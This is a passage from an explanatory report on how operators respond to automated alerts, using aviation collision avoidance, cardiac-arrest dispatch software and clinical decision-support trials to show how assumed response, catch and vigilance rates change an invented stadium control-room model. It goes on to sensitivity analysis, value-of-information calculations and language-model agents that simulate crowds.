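### How much the imaginary pilot flatters the system

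Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, estimated what happens when a pilot does not respond. They simulated 500,000 encounters based on American radar data and counted near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Their main measure was the *risk ratio*, the chance of a near collision with TCAS divided by the chance without it.

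With TCAS in both aircraft and both pilots behaving as the standard model assumes, the risk ratio was 1.59%, meaning TCAS reduced near collisions by more than 98%. When one pilot ignored the advisories, the ratio rose to 9.61%. Nearly half of that risk came from near collisions that happened only because of TCAS, for example when one aircraft manoeuvred into the path of another whose pilot had ignored the advisories.

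Something similar happened over Überlingen in Germany in 2002. One crew descended as its TCAS instructed. The other crew also descended, following an air traffic controller instead of its own TCAS. The aircraft collided and 71 people died. Version 7.1 was partly an attempt to make TCAS reverse its instructions sooner in such situations.

Espindle and colleagues did not report a risk ratio for realistic compliance, but their figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose each pilot responds with probability 0.56, independently of the other, and that TCAS has no effect when neither responds. Both respond in 31% of encounters, one responds in 49% and neither responds in 19%. The risk ratio is then

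$$0.56^2 \times 1.59\% + 2 \times 0.56 \times 0.44 \times 9.61\% + 0.44^2 \times 100\% \approx 24.6\%.$$

The 24.6% is about 15 times the 1.59% for two perfect pilots, although at that rate TCAS still prevents three quarters of near collisions. At 90% compliance, the same calculation gives 4.0%. The 24.6% may be too high, because the 56% comes from mostly harmless encounters.

The risk ratio also depends on the airspace. With an older model of European encounters, it was 2.0% when both pilots responded and 20.2% when one did not. European aircraft were more often climbing or descending, which makes their future altitude harder to predict.

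Giving every simulated pilot the average response rate can also understate the risk of collision. Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million encounters and compared several models of pilot response. In one, every pilot who received a climb or descend advisory had a 66% chance of responding. In another, the chance depended on the features of the encounter but still averaged 66%. Near collisions were more common in the second model because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where responding would have helped most.

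Suppose a stadium's software raises 100 genuine alerts, 80 about minor crowding and 20 about serious crowding. The serious alerts tend to come when the radio is busiest, and the operator acts on only 4 of them, compared with 56 of the minor ones. The overall response rate is 60%, and a model that applies it to every alert predicts that the operator deals with 12 of the serious hazards instead of 4.

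Londner and Moss's simulation also has weaknesses. It applies response rates from mostly safe encounters to dangerous ones. It also assumes that pilots always respond to advisories other than climb and descend, but the European pilots correctly followed fewer than 70% of level-off advisories, even under the generous method.

Variation in the pilot's delay matters too. *Development of a Collision Avoidance Validation and Evaluation Tool (CAVEAT)* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulator in which pilots' responses and sensor errors vary from run to run. Compared with fixed values, this variation sometimes changed the average distance between the aircraft. More importantly, it changed the extremes, which include the closest passes.

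The earlier safety study was still useful. Espindle and colleagues wanted to know whether airlines should upgrade from version 7.0 to version 7.1, and the upgrade was safer at every response rate they tested. Their assumptions about the pilot affected the size of the benefit but not which version ranked as safer.

Monitoring real pilots also led to improvements in the collision-avoidance software, TCAS II. In version 7.0, one spoken advisory was "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", and pilots surprisingly often changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off". A stadium that measures a low response rate could likewise rewrite its alerts before concluding that its operators are careless.

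### From recorded calls to live dispatchers

Emergency call centres provide a more direct test of AI support. When a caller describes someone who has collapsed, the dispatcher must quickly recognise a cardiac arrest and explain how to perform chest compressions. Researchers in Copenhagen tested software first on recorded calls and then on live ones. Both studies are several years old, and speech recognition has improved greatly since, but few other projects have done both kinds of test.

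In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest in emergency calls* (2019), Blomberg and colleagues ran machine-learning software on 108,607 emergency calls from 2014, including 918 for cardiac arrest. The software recognised 84.1% of the arrests in a median of 44 seconds, compared with 72.5% in a median of 54 seconds for the dispatchers who had taken the calls. It also raised more false alarms. A modeller might reasonably have predicted from these results that giving dispatchers the alerts would bring a large benefit.

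Blomberg and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021). The software analysed 169,049 live calls in 2018 and 2019 and flagged 5,242 as suspected arrests, of which only one in eight was confirmed. Dispatchers saw an alert for about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random.

Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests with the alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without it (90.5%). The difference is 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −1.6 to 6.8), so the trial neither showed that the alerts helped nor ruled out a useful benefit.

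The software was still good at recognising arrests. It flagged 85.0% of them during the trial, while dispatchers without alerts recognised 77.5%. Its main limitation was that it mostly flagged arrests the dispatchers could recognise anyway. Of every 1,000 arrests, unaided dispatchers would miss roughly 225, and the software would flag only about 81 of those. The catch rate, meaning the share of dispatchers' misses that the software flags, was therefore closer to 0.4 than to the 0.85 expected if the software and dispatchers made errors independently.

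The trial also gives a rough estimate of the response rate. Without an alert, dispatchers missed 9.5% of the flagged arrests, and the alert reduced this by 2.6 percentage points. If the alerts had no other effect, dispatchers acted on about 27% of the alerts that could have corrected a miss. The confidence interval includes values from zero to about 70%.

A more recent hospital trial had better results. It tested CONCERN, an early-warning system that uses nurses' records to identify patients who may be deteriorating. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that the system shortened the average hospital stay by more than half a day and reduced the risk of sepsis by 7.5%. Patients were also about 25% more likely to be moved to intensive care, which suggests that staff acted on the warnings. CONCERN may have succeeded partly because its warnings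 reflect worries that nurses already have, so a warning may confirm a nurse's judgement and help persuade a doctor.

The trial measured patients' outcomes but did not separate the catch rate from the response rate. The outcomes matter more to a hospital deciding whether to install the system, but a modeller needs the separate rates to predict how a different alert would perform.

### When the advice is right, and when it is wrong

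Experimenters can deliberately show people wrong advice, which would be unethical with real patients. Morey, Rayo and Woods did this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant assessed ten patients from their vital signs and laboratory results and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Depending on the case, participants also saw an AI prediction of an emergency, AI notes on relevant data, both or neither.

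Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, even when notes on the same screen did not support the prediction. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it. Performance meant higher concern for emergency patients and lower concern for the others, so the percentages do not translate directly into a response rate.

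They do show why an average can mislead. If a right prediction improved performance by 55% and a wrong one reduced it by 100%, the AI would have to be right about 65% of the time to break even. The threshold would be lower if wrong predictions did less harm. The stadium formula does not include this harm.

Experienced emergency staff behaved very differently. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 medical providers to judge simulated cases of injured children under time pressure. The providers decided whether each of 12 patients needed a blood transfusion and whether each needed brain surgery. They had no AI support in some cases, an AI summary of the patient's information in others, and the summary with a recommendation in the rest. The researchers wrote the AI's output themselves and made 75% of the recommendations correct.

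Participants made better decisions with the summary and recommendation than without support (odds ratio for a correct decision 1.80, 95% CI 1.21 to 2.70). Accuracy rose from about 56% to between 64% and 68%, and participants took no longer to decide. The summary alone did not clearly improve their decisions.

Yet the participants rarely changed their minds. Of the 306 decisions for which the AI had a correct recommendation, 103 ended before the recommendation appeared. In another 66, the participant had already chosen the wrong answer when the correct recommendation came. Participants switched to the right answer in 15 of these 66 cases (23%) and kept the wrong one in the other 51.

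This reluctance also protected participants from bad advice. In 31 cases, an incorrect recommendation appeared after the participant had already chosen the right answer, and the participant switched in only two. The overall benefit may therefore have come partly from the summary or from a general prompt to think again, as well as from people accepting good advice. Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference in participants' accuracy between correct and incorrect recommendations, which fits this explanation.

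Timing and expertise could both explain why these results differ from those of the nursing study. The nursing students saw the prediction while they were still forming a view, whereas the emergency staff usually saw the recommendation after choosing an answer. The emergency staff were also mostly specialists in these decisions, and twelve of them said they ignored the recommendations. A stadium operator may behave more like the students when an alert concerns an entrance they have not looked at, and more like the emergency staff when they have just checked it.

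### Counting the same evidence twice

Operators can also go wrong when they take the software's advice seriously. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a person and an AI rely on some of the same evidence. If an operator and the software both use the same blocked camera to judge that an entrance is calm, their agreement seems reassuring but adds no information. Treating such judgements as independent is called *correlation neglect*.

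In their model, a person and an AI each have evidence about a yes-or-no question. The person's evidence is $\ell_H$ and the AI's is $\ell_A$, with positive numbers favouring "yes". A person who neglects the overlap decides by the sign of

$$\ell_H + \beta\,\ell_A,$$

where $\beta$ is trust in the AI. A value of 1 means taking its evidence at face value. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

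Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time alone, the software is right 70% of the time, and the operator trusts it fully. If their evidence doesn't overlap, Kong and colleagues' formula gives the pair an accuracy of 83.9%. If the operator already knows 90% of the software's evidence, accuracy falls to 79.1%, slightly worse than the operator alone. An ideal operator who allowed for the overlap would reach 80.1%.

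In this example, double-counting lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. Most of the difference from 83.9% comes from the overlap itself, because the software adds little new information. Both figures are far below Radpour's 94% for the same two accuracies, because Kong and colleagues' operator has to settle on one answer when the software disagrees.

In the model, making a weak AI somewhat more accurate can also make the pair less accurate if the overlap is greater than $1 - \beta/2$, because the operator has more shared evidence to count twice. With 90% overlap and full trust, joint accuracy falls slightly, from 79.4% to 79.1%, when the AI's accuracy rises from 60% to 70%.

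People may trust the AI too little for this to happen often. Kong and colleagues fitted the model to 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the AI only about 29% of the weight they should have. GPT-4o, the better of the two language models, would have been more accurate alone than paired with a person. The questions were low-risk and participants could take their time, so operators in a control room may trust an AI more or less than these participants did.

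An earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. Kong and colleagues shorten this to a finding that human-AI teams perform worse on average, which leaves out what the teams were compared with.

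When a stadium must keep an operator in charge, the most relevant comparison is between people with AI support and people alone. The review therefore gives some reason to expect a benefit, though its experiments covered many kinds of task and used AI systems that are now old.

### Does having the software make people less watchful?

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about the vigilance loss. A participant who spends an hour with new software knows that someone is watching and has no time to develop bad habits, so observing habits that form over months requires a longer study.

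Even a large randomised trial can miss a loss of vigilance. The Copenhagen trial randomised which calls produced an alert, so the same dispatchers handled calls with and without one. If expecting alerts had made them listen less carefully, they would have done worse in both groups, and comparing the groups would not have revealed it. To measure vigilance loss, a trial has to give the software to some call centres or shifts and withhold it from others. The CONCERN trial assigned whole hospital units, so its results include any loss of vigilance among staff who used the system.

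Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, which Park and colleagues also used to estimate how quickly people lose skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using AI to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

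This was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. It also measured doctors' performance with the AI switched off, whereas the vigilance loss concerns how well people watch while it is running. Doctors might watch even less closely when they expect the AI to find things, or they might be most careless just after losing it.

There are also two ways to apply the result to the stadium. If the operator's own-detection rate fell by the same 6 points, it would drop from 80% to 74%. If it fell by the same proportion as the doctors' rate, about a fifth, it would drop to 63%. The colonoscopy figures don't show which comparison is better.

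### What the measurements do to the stadium result

For all three rates in the control-room model, the closest measurements are less favourable than the convenient assumptions.

| Rate | Convenient assumption | Closest measurement | Main problem with using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, $c$ | The same as the software's overall detection rate, 0.85 in Copenhagen | About 0.4 for arrests that dispatchers missed | A rough calculation from the trial's totals |
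| Response rate, $r$ | 1 | 0.23 among emergency staff, about 0.27 among dispatchers, 0.56 among American pilots | Small samples for the first two, and mostly harmless encounters for the pilots |
| Vigilance loss, $d$ | 0 | 0.06 in colonoscopy | Measured without the AI, in a very different job |

With a catch rate of 0.40, a response rate of 0.27 and no vigilance loss, timely detection in the stadium would be 82.2%. With the pilots' response rate of 0.56, it would be 84.5%. Both improve on the operator's 80%, but by much less than the 14 points in the most favourable row of the earlier table. A vigilance loss of 2.4 points would cancel the benefit in the first case, and a loss of 5.8 points would cancel it in the second. The fall in colonoscopy was slightly larger than 5.8 points.

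These numbers are useful as a check on a modeller's choices, but no stadium should adopt them as its own, since they come from four different jobs. A study that assumes a response rate of 0.95 should explain why its operators would respond so much more reliably than pilots, who train for these alerts and whose lives depend on them.

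## How should uncertainty in the estimates be carried into the conclusion?

A stadium that cannot justify a single response rate can give the model a range instead. Suppose its experts put the response rate $r$ between 0.40 and 0.95, the catch rate $c$ between 0.30 and 0.70, and the vigilance loss $d$ between 0 and 0.10. The operator's own-detection rate stays at 0.80. Subtracting it from the control-room formula leaves the gain from having the software:

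$$G = (0.20 + d)\cdot c\cdot r - d.$$

At the midpoints of the three ranges,

$$G = 0.25 \times 0.50 \times 0.675 - 0.05 = 0.034,$$

so the software adds 3.4 percentage points to timely detection.

### Varying the inputs together

The usual next step is to move one input to each end of its range while the others stay at their midpoints.

| Input varied | Gain at its worst value | Gain at its best value |
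|---|---|---|
| Response rate, $r$ | 0.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Catch rate, $c$ | 0.1 points | 6.8 points |
| Vigilance loss, $d$ | 0.1 points | 6.8 points |

The gain never falls below zero, and a modeller could easily conclude that the software is safe to buy. But nothing prevents a stadium from having a low response rate, a low catch rate and a large vigilance loss all at once. The worst and best combinations are

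$$0.30 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 - 0.10 = -0.064, \qquad 0.20 \times 0.70 \times 0.95 - 0 = 0.133,$$

or a loss of 6.4 points and a gain of 13.3.

Most of this difference is the sum of three separate effects. Each unfavourable value lowers the result by about 3.4 points, and adding the three turns a gain of 3.4 points into a loss of about 6.7. The remaining 0.3 points come from *interaction*, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. For example, a better catch rate helps more if the operator acts on more of the alerts. Vigilance loss also interacts with the other two inputs. A vigilance loss of 0.10 lowers the result by 8.8 points when the software rarely makes up for a missed hazard, and by about 3.4 points when it often does.

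These interactions happen to cancel almost completely in the worst combination, but not elsewhere. When both rates and the vigilance loss are at their highest, adding the separate effects predicts a gain of 6.9 points, but the formula gives 10.0.

The table's reassuring result also depends on where the experts ended their range. A response rate of 0.40 gives a gain of exactly zero, and the rates estimated for emergency staff and dispatchers were lower, at 0.23 and 0.27. At 0.27, with the other inputs at their midpoints, the software would leave the stadium 1.6 points worse off.

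### Which input matters most?

*Global sensitivity analysis* varies all the inputs together and measures how much each contributes to the variation in the result. It needs a probability distribution for every input. If every value within each range is equally likely and the inputs are independent, the average gain is still 3.4 points, with a standard deviation of 3.4, and the software does harm in about 17% of combinations.

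Two indices divide up the variance of the result, $V(y)$. For an input $x_i$, with $x_{\sim i}$ standing for all the other inputs, Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, give them as

$$S_i = \frac{V_{x_i}\left[E_{x_{\sim i}}(y \mid x_i)\right]}{V(y)}, \qquad T_i = \frac{E_{x_{\sim i}}\left[V_{x_i}(y \mid x_{\sim i})\right]}{V(y)}.$$

The *first-order index* $S_i$ is the share of the variance in the gain that would disappear, on average, if the true response rate were known. To find it, the analyst averages the gain over all other inputs at each response rate and measures how much that average varies as the response rate changes. The *total-effect index* $T_i$ is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when every input except the response rate is fixed, so it includes every interaction involving the response rate.

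The gap $T_i - S_i$ therefore measures interactions. An input can have a first-order index of zero and still matter. For instance, a louder alert tone might help the operator on quiet afternoons and distract them just as much on busy nights, so its average effect is zero. Before fixing an input at one value, an analyst should check that its total-effect index is close to zero.

For most models, the analyst has to estimate both indices by sampling. Puy and colleagues describe a design that starts with two independent tables of random inputs, A and B, each with $N$ rows. For each input, the analyst copies A and replaces that input's column with the one from B. Each row of the copy differs from the matching row of A only in that input, so comparing their outputs gives the total effect. The first-order effect comes from comparing the copy with B, because their matching rows share only that input.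 With three inputs and 10,000 rows, the design requires 50,000 runs, which a laptop can do in moments for a formula this simple.

The control-room formula is simple enough to calculate the indices exactly.

| Input | First-order index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate, $r$ | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Catch rate, $c$ | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Vigilance loss, $d$ | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.97, so interactions account for only about 3% of the variance. No input dominates, and research on one of them alone would leave about two thirds of the variance in place.

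These indices assume independent inputs, which may be wrong here. An operator who trusts the software probably acts on more of its alerts and also watches less closely. If the response rate and the vigilance loss were perfectly correlated, results would range from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 10.0, a much narrower range than before. An analyst who samples the inputs separately is therefore implicitly assuming that operators' response rate and vigilance loss are unrelated.

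Many published studies don't adequately test how uncertainty in their inputs affects their results. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019), Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. Of these, 34% varied one input at a time, 41% used a global method, and the other 25% had no sensitivity analysis or an unclear one. One-at-a-time analysis is adequate only for linear models, and only 7% of the models were demonstrably linear. The paper's abstract gives 42% instead of 34%, which matches the field-by-field table in the 2017 preprint. That table lists 215 one-at-a-time analyses and 297 global ones, but counts a paper once for each field it belongs to.

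The survey covers papers from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis prominently, so it cannot show how many modellers skip it. *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026) still tests one setting at a time. In its simulation, a language model assesses people's risk every seven days, and the program changes their social contact if the share at high risk passes a threshold. Moving the threshold from 0.40 to 0.30 or 0.50 did not change the outcome, and neither did changing the cap on the size of each adjustment. But on the one day the paper describes in detail, the share at high risk was 0.23, below every threshold tested. If that was typical, the program made no adjustments and the cap could not have affected the outcome. Only a test that changed the threshold and the cap together could show whether the cap matters.

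### When nobody can defend a probability distribution

The 17% chance of harm comes partly from treating every value in each range as equally likely. It would fall to about 8% if the experts thought values near the midpoints were more likely and the analyst used triangular distributions over the same ranges. Experts can often defend the ends of a range but not a claim about how likely the values between them are. Analysts use the term *deep uncertainty* for cases where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the possibilities are.

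A **break-even map** needs no probabilities. It shows how large the vigilance loss can become before the software stops helping.

| | $r = 0.40$ | $r = 0.675$ | $r = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 0.30$ | 2.7 points | 5.1 points | 8.0 points |
| $c = 0.50$ | 5.0 points | 10.2 points | 18.1 points |
| $c = 0.70$ | 7.8 points | 17.9 points | 39.7 points |

The experts put the vigilance loss at no more than 10 points, so the software helps in every cell with a figure above 10. It helps throughout the experts' range if it rescues at least a third of the hazards the operator misses ($c \cdot r \ge 1/3$) or if the vigilance loss stays below 2.7 points. People who disagree about the likely response rate can still agree on the conditions under which the software helps.

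With 30 inputs, nobody can draw such a map, so the analyst can use **scenario discovery** instead. The analyst runs the model for thousands of combinations of inputs, marks those in which the software does harm, and uses an algorithm to search for a simple description of them. In the control-room model, one description is "all three inputs on the unfavourable side of their midpoints". It covers an eighth of all the combinations but about 60% of the harmful ones, and the software does harm in 82% of the combinations it covers. A tighter description would include fewer harmless combinations but miss more of the harmful ones. These percentages describe the sampled combinations and are not forecasts.

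**Robust decision making** uses these results to improve the options. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* presents it as a cycle in which analysts propose a strategy, find the conditions under which it fails, and weigh the drawbacks of protecting against them. The aim is a strategy that does reasonably well across many possible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

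Suppose the stadium requires its operator to check every entrance by eye every ten minutes, and that this limits the vigilance loss to at most 2 points. The checks also take time, which lowers both ends of the range for the response rate by 0.05. With these invented figures, the gain ranges from 0.3 to 12.6 points. The stadium gives up 0.7 points in the best case and avoids a loss of 6.4 points in the worst.

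Without such an option, the choice depends on what "robust" means. A manager who wants the best worst case should refuse the software, since refusing it can't make detection worse. One who wants to minimise the largest possible regret should buy it, because refusing could forgo 13.3 points while buying could lose only 6.4. Both rules are reasonable, and further modelling can't settle which one a stadium should use.

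### When the ranking survives but the size does not

Suppose two versions of the software raise equally many false alarms and leave the operator equally watchful, but the newer one catches an extra 10 percentage points of the operator's misses. The difference in timely detection between them is

$$(0.20 + d)\cdot 0.10 \cdot r,$$

which is positive for every response rate and vigilance loss in the experts' ranges. It could be as little as 0.8 points or as much as 2.9. The stadium can therefore choose the newer version with confidence, provided that it costs no more, while knowing little about how much better it is.

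The ranking of options often stays the same when they share their main uncertainties. For example, if operators ignore most alerts, both versions of the software perform worse. The comparison between software and no software is more sensitive to uncertainty because the vigilance loss affects only the option with software.

*CAPIRE* (2025) simulates how teacher strikes and inflation affect engineering students. Varying the students' assumed resilience or the point at which they give up changed the dropout rate, but the relative effects of strikes and inflation stayed stable. This supports a claim about which pressure matters more in the model, but not about any particular dropout rate.

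### More runs do not help with wrong assumptions

Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. At the midpoint settings, simulating a million hazards instead of 10,000 reduces it from about ±0.7 percentage points to ±0.07, but the gain still varies from −6.4 to +13.3 percentage points across the experts' ranges.

*CAPIRE* reports that going from 100 to 500 runs per scenario narrowed the confidence intervals without changing the estimates. This is good evidence that 100 runs were enough, but it doesn't test the assumptions, which were the same in every run.

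Under time pressure, modellers may check only the random error. According to *comokit4py* (2026), the team behind the epidemic model COMOKIT did this during the first outbreak of March 2020. They tested how much chance affected the results, but left the parameters at default values from the literature because officials needed an answer quickly. One module alone has more than 58 parameters. Testing ten values for each of 58 parameters would require $10^{58}$ combinations (the paper incorrectly gives $58^{10}$, or about $4 \times 10^{17}$), so sampling is the only practical approach.

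### Changing the model itself

All these methods vary the numbers in the formula without changing the formula itself. The control-room formula keeps the response rate constant over time for every value of $r$ between 0.40 and 0.95. Analysts call doubt about a model's structure *structural uncertainty*. The simplest way to examine it is to build a second model and compare the conclusions.

One plausible change is to let the response rate fall as false alarms accumulate. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, a 1995 experiment, 138 students worked on a demanding task with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. "Probability matching" means responding to alarms about as often as they have proved true. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a British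 study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. That study relied partly on self-reports and compared different nurses at one point in time, so busy wards might explain both the alerts and the overrides.

The stadium's software produces 120 false alarms in a season at the rate of four per event assumed earlier, and about 14% of its alerts are genuine. The table compares three versions of the model, with the catch rate and the vigilance loss set to their midpoints. The 0.5% figure is invented.

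| Response rate | Gain at first | After one season | After two seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.675 | +3.4 points | +3.4 points | +3.4 points |
| Starts at 0.675 and falls by 0.5% with each false alarm | +3.4 points | −0.4 points | −2.5 points |
| Matches the share of genuine alerts, 0.14 | −3.3 points | −3.3 points | −3.3 points |

In the second version, the benefit is gone by the 27th event. A one-month trial would have looked like a success.

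Changing the model's structure can also reverse a ranking. A more sensitive setting might raise the catch rate from 0.50 to 0.70 and the software's overall detection rate from 70% to 85%, but triple the number of false alarms. With a constant response rate, the sensitive setting does better, at 6.8 points against 3.4. If the operator's response rate instead matches the share of alerts that are genuine, which drops to about 6%, the sensitive setting does worse, at −3.9 points against −3.3. A supplier who tuned the software with the constant-rate model would choose the wrong setting for an operator who responds in this second way.

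Even the two declining versions don't distinguish between people who may ignore alerts because they have too much to process and those who may do so because they have seen the same alert too many times. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) set out to test this distinction among clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. An overloaded operator might recover when the workload falls, but a desensitised one might not, so each explanation needs its own equation.

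A modeller can't test every model structure, but comparing two or three that operators find believable will at least show whether the conclusion depends on the choice among them.

### CovidSim

One of the best-known uncertainty analyses of a model used in government examined CovidSim, Imperial College London's epidemic simulation, which helped move British policy towards suppressing the coronavirus in March 2020. The original report gave single figures for each scenario, such as a predicted total of 8,700 deaths in one scenario with the strictest control of infections.

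Researchers outside Imperial later treated the inputs as uncertain. CovidSim has 940 inputs, many of which are not used for this disease. With advice from the model's developers, they tested 60, kept the 19 that mattered most, and ran the model 3,000 times per scenario. For the strictly controlled scenario, the average predicted number of deaths was almost twice the original figure, which was near the low end of the range containing the middle 68% of results. A few combinations of inputs led to five or six times as many deaths. In a second, less strict scenario, the model reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days with the original settings, but in fewer than 200 days with other plausible settings.

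The analysis showed that each of the original numbers was one result from a wide and lopsided range, nearer the optimistic end than the middle. Three inputs accounted for between half and two thirds of the variance: how well social distancing worked, how soon infected people began to isolate, and how long people carried the infection before passing it on. The first two describe how people respond to a policy, much as the response rate does in the control room.

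Yet neither range matched the deaths Britain recorded, because the simulated epidemic started too slowly. Varying 19 inputs did not correct this error, which lay in how the researchers set up the scenario or in the model's structure. Both scenarios also used the same package of measures, so the analysis did not test the report's main message that the country would need several measures at once.

### What is worth measuring?

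A stadium that can't reduce every uncertainty can use *value of information* analysis to choose which ones to reduce. This method, which health services use to decide what research to fund, estimates how much better a decision would be if the decision-maker knew more. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) defines the value of perfect information as the expected result of deciding with all uncertainty removed, minus the expected result of deciding with what is known now.

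To see how this works, suppose there are only two possible cases. With probability 0.4 the stadium is the worst case and the software costs it 6.4 points. With probability 0.6 it is the best case and gains 13.3. Buying now is worth

$$0.4 \times (-6.4) + 0.6 \times 13.3 = 5.4 \text{ points}$$

on average, so a stadium that has to decide today should buy. If it could find out its case first, it would buy only in the good case, and the average would be

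$$0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 13.3 = 8.0 \text{ points}.$$

Knowing the case first is therefore worth 2.6 points. With 30 hazards a year, that is about three quarters of a hazard per year.

Including the software's price can change the decision. If the software costs £100,000 a year and the stadium values each additional hazard dealt with in time at £50,000, buying gains about £99,500 a year in the good case and loses £196,000 in the bad case. Buying now would lose £18,700 a year on average, so the stadium should not buy without more evidence. Finding out which case holds before deciding would be worth up to £59,700 a year, because the stadium could then buy only in the good case.

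The two-case example exaggerates the value of information because it leaves out everything between the extremes. The next table shows how much the stadium would gain, on average, from learning the exact value of one or more inputs before deciding. It returns to the full ranges, with all values equally likely, and again leaves out the price.

| What the stadium learns | Value |
|---|---|
| Any one of $r$, $c$ or $d$ | 0 points |
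| $r$ and $c$ | 0.07 points |
| $c$ and $d$ | 0.16 points |
| $r$ and $d$ | 0.17 points |
| All three | 0.28 points |

Each input accounts for about a third of the variance, yet learning any single one has no value because it could not change the decision. Even if the response rate were 0.40, the worst value in its range, the expected gain would be zero, so the stadium would have no reason to choose differently. Fenwick and colleagues therefore warn that the most uncertain input isn't always the one most worth studying, and recommend valuing inputs in groups when one study could measure them together. Here the best pair is the response rate and the vigilance loss, since a trial with real operators could measure both.

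At 30 hazards a year, 0.17 points amounts to about one hazard in 20 years, which would hardly justify the cost of a trial. But if the software must add at least 3 points to be worth buying, learning the exact value of any one input is worth 0.62 to 0.65 points, because each input could then change the decision.

A real study would provide less than perfect information, so these values are upper limits on what a study could be worth. If the limit is below the cost of the study, Fenwick and colleagues advise stopping there. If it is above the cost, the analyst can estimate what a study of a given size would be worth and subtract its cost.

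The method also accounts only for uncertainty in the inputs the model includes. Leaving an input out amounts to treating it as known, as Fenwick and colleagues point out. The constant-response model has no false-alarm rate, so the method assigns no value to measuring one, although false alarms determined the result in the two alternative structures.

### Do wide ranges make every result inconclusive?

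Modellers have a practical reason to avoid reporting the full uncertainty, because a client who pays for a study may feel cheated by an answer of "somewhere between −6.4 and +13.3 points". Puy and colleagues repeat a description of global sensitivity analysis as "destructive honesty", because the uncertainty it uncovers can make a model nearly useless for policy. Saltelli and colleagues note that this prospect tempts modellers to adjust the input ranges until the result looks respectable.

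Sometimes the complaint is correct, and the model's estimates are too imprecise to answer the question. If the client wants to know next season's benefit to within two points, these ranges are too wide, and hiding them would not make the estimate more accurate.

But if all the plausible results fall on the same side of the stadium's threshold, the decision is clear however far apart they are. This is why the choice of the newer version of the software over the older one was clear, and why, on the model's assumptions, the software is worth having wherever it catches at least a third of the hazards that would otherwise be missed. Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, a summary of work at RAND, propose calling such a model "valid for exploratory analysis" and stating its main assumptions alongside. A manager can then use the model to find out when the software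 fails without treating the midpoint of its results as a forecast.

Ranges can also be too wide. A modeller who cautiously lets the response rate range from 0 to 1 ignores what the experts know, and an opponent of the software could use an equally wide range to block any purchase. Saltelli and colleagues observe that regulated companies tend to exaggerate uncertainty to deter regulation, while regulators tend to play it down. Each end of a range therefore needs a reason. For the response rate, the modeller should be able to explain why 0.40 is believable but 0.27, the rate dispatchers appear to have achieved, is not.

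## Can language-model agents replace missing data about operators and crowds?

A modeller who hasn't measured how often operators respond to alerts could ask a language model to play the operator, show it a thousand alerts and count how often it acts. This might take an afternoon and would produce a precise-looking percentage. Researchers have already used language models to simulate spectators, survey respondents, reactor crews and expert panels, and some have compared the results with real people's responses.

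### How a language model plays a person

An *agent* is a simulated person, and here a language model makes the agent's decisions. In *Model Capacity Frontier*, the stadium study mentioned earlier, 12,278 agents leave a university commencement (a graduation ceremony). The prompt describes the language model as "one person at the end of a university commencement" and includes what that person would know, such as their location, messages from their family and how crowded each route is. It then lists possible actions, such as waiting two minutes, walking to the front of the stage for photographs or leaving by a named exit. The language model replies with one action, a short reason and a proposed plan for the family, whose members adopt the most popular plan.

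A separate program handles physical movement. It finds a route around the seats and sets the agent's speed with the formula

$$v = \min\left(v^0,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{s - \ell}{T}\right)\right),$$

where $v^0$ is the speed the agent would like to walk, $s$ is the free distance to the person ahead, $\ell$ is the gap people leave when standing still and $T$ is a time gap in seconds. With 1 metre free, a standing gap of 0.4 metres and a time gap of 1 second, the agent walks at no more than 0.6 metres per second, however urgently it wants to leave. The program asks the language model for a new plan when something changes, for example when a relative arrives or the agent has been stuck for a minute, and otherwise every five minutes.

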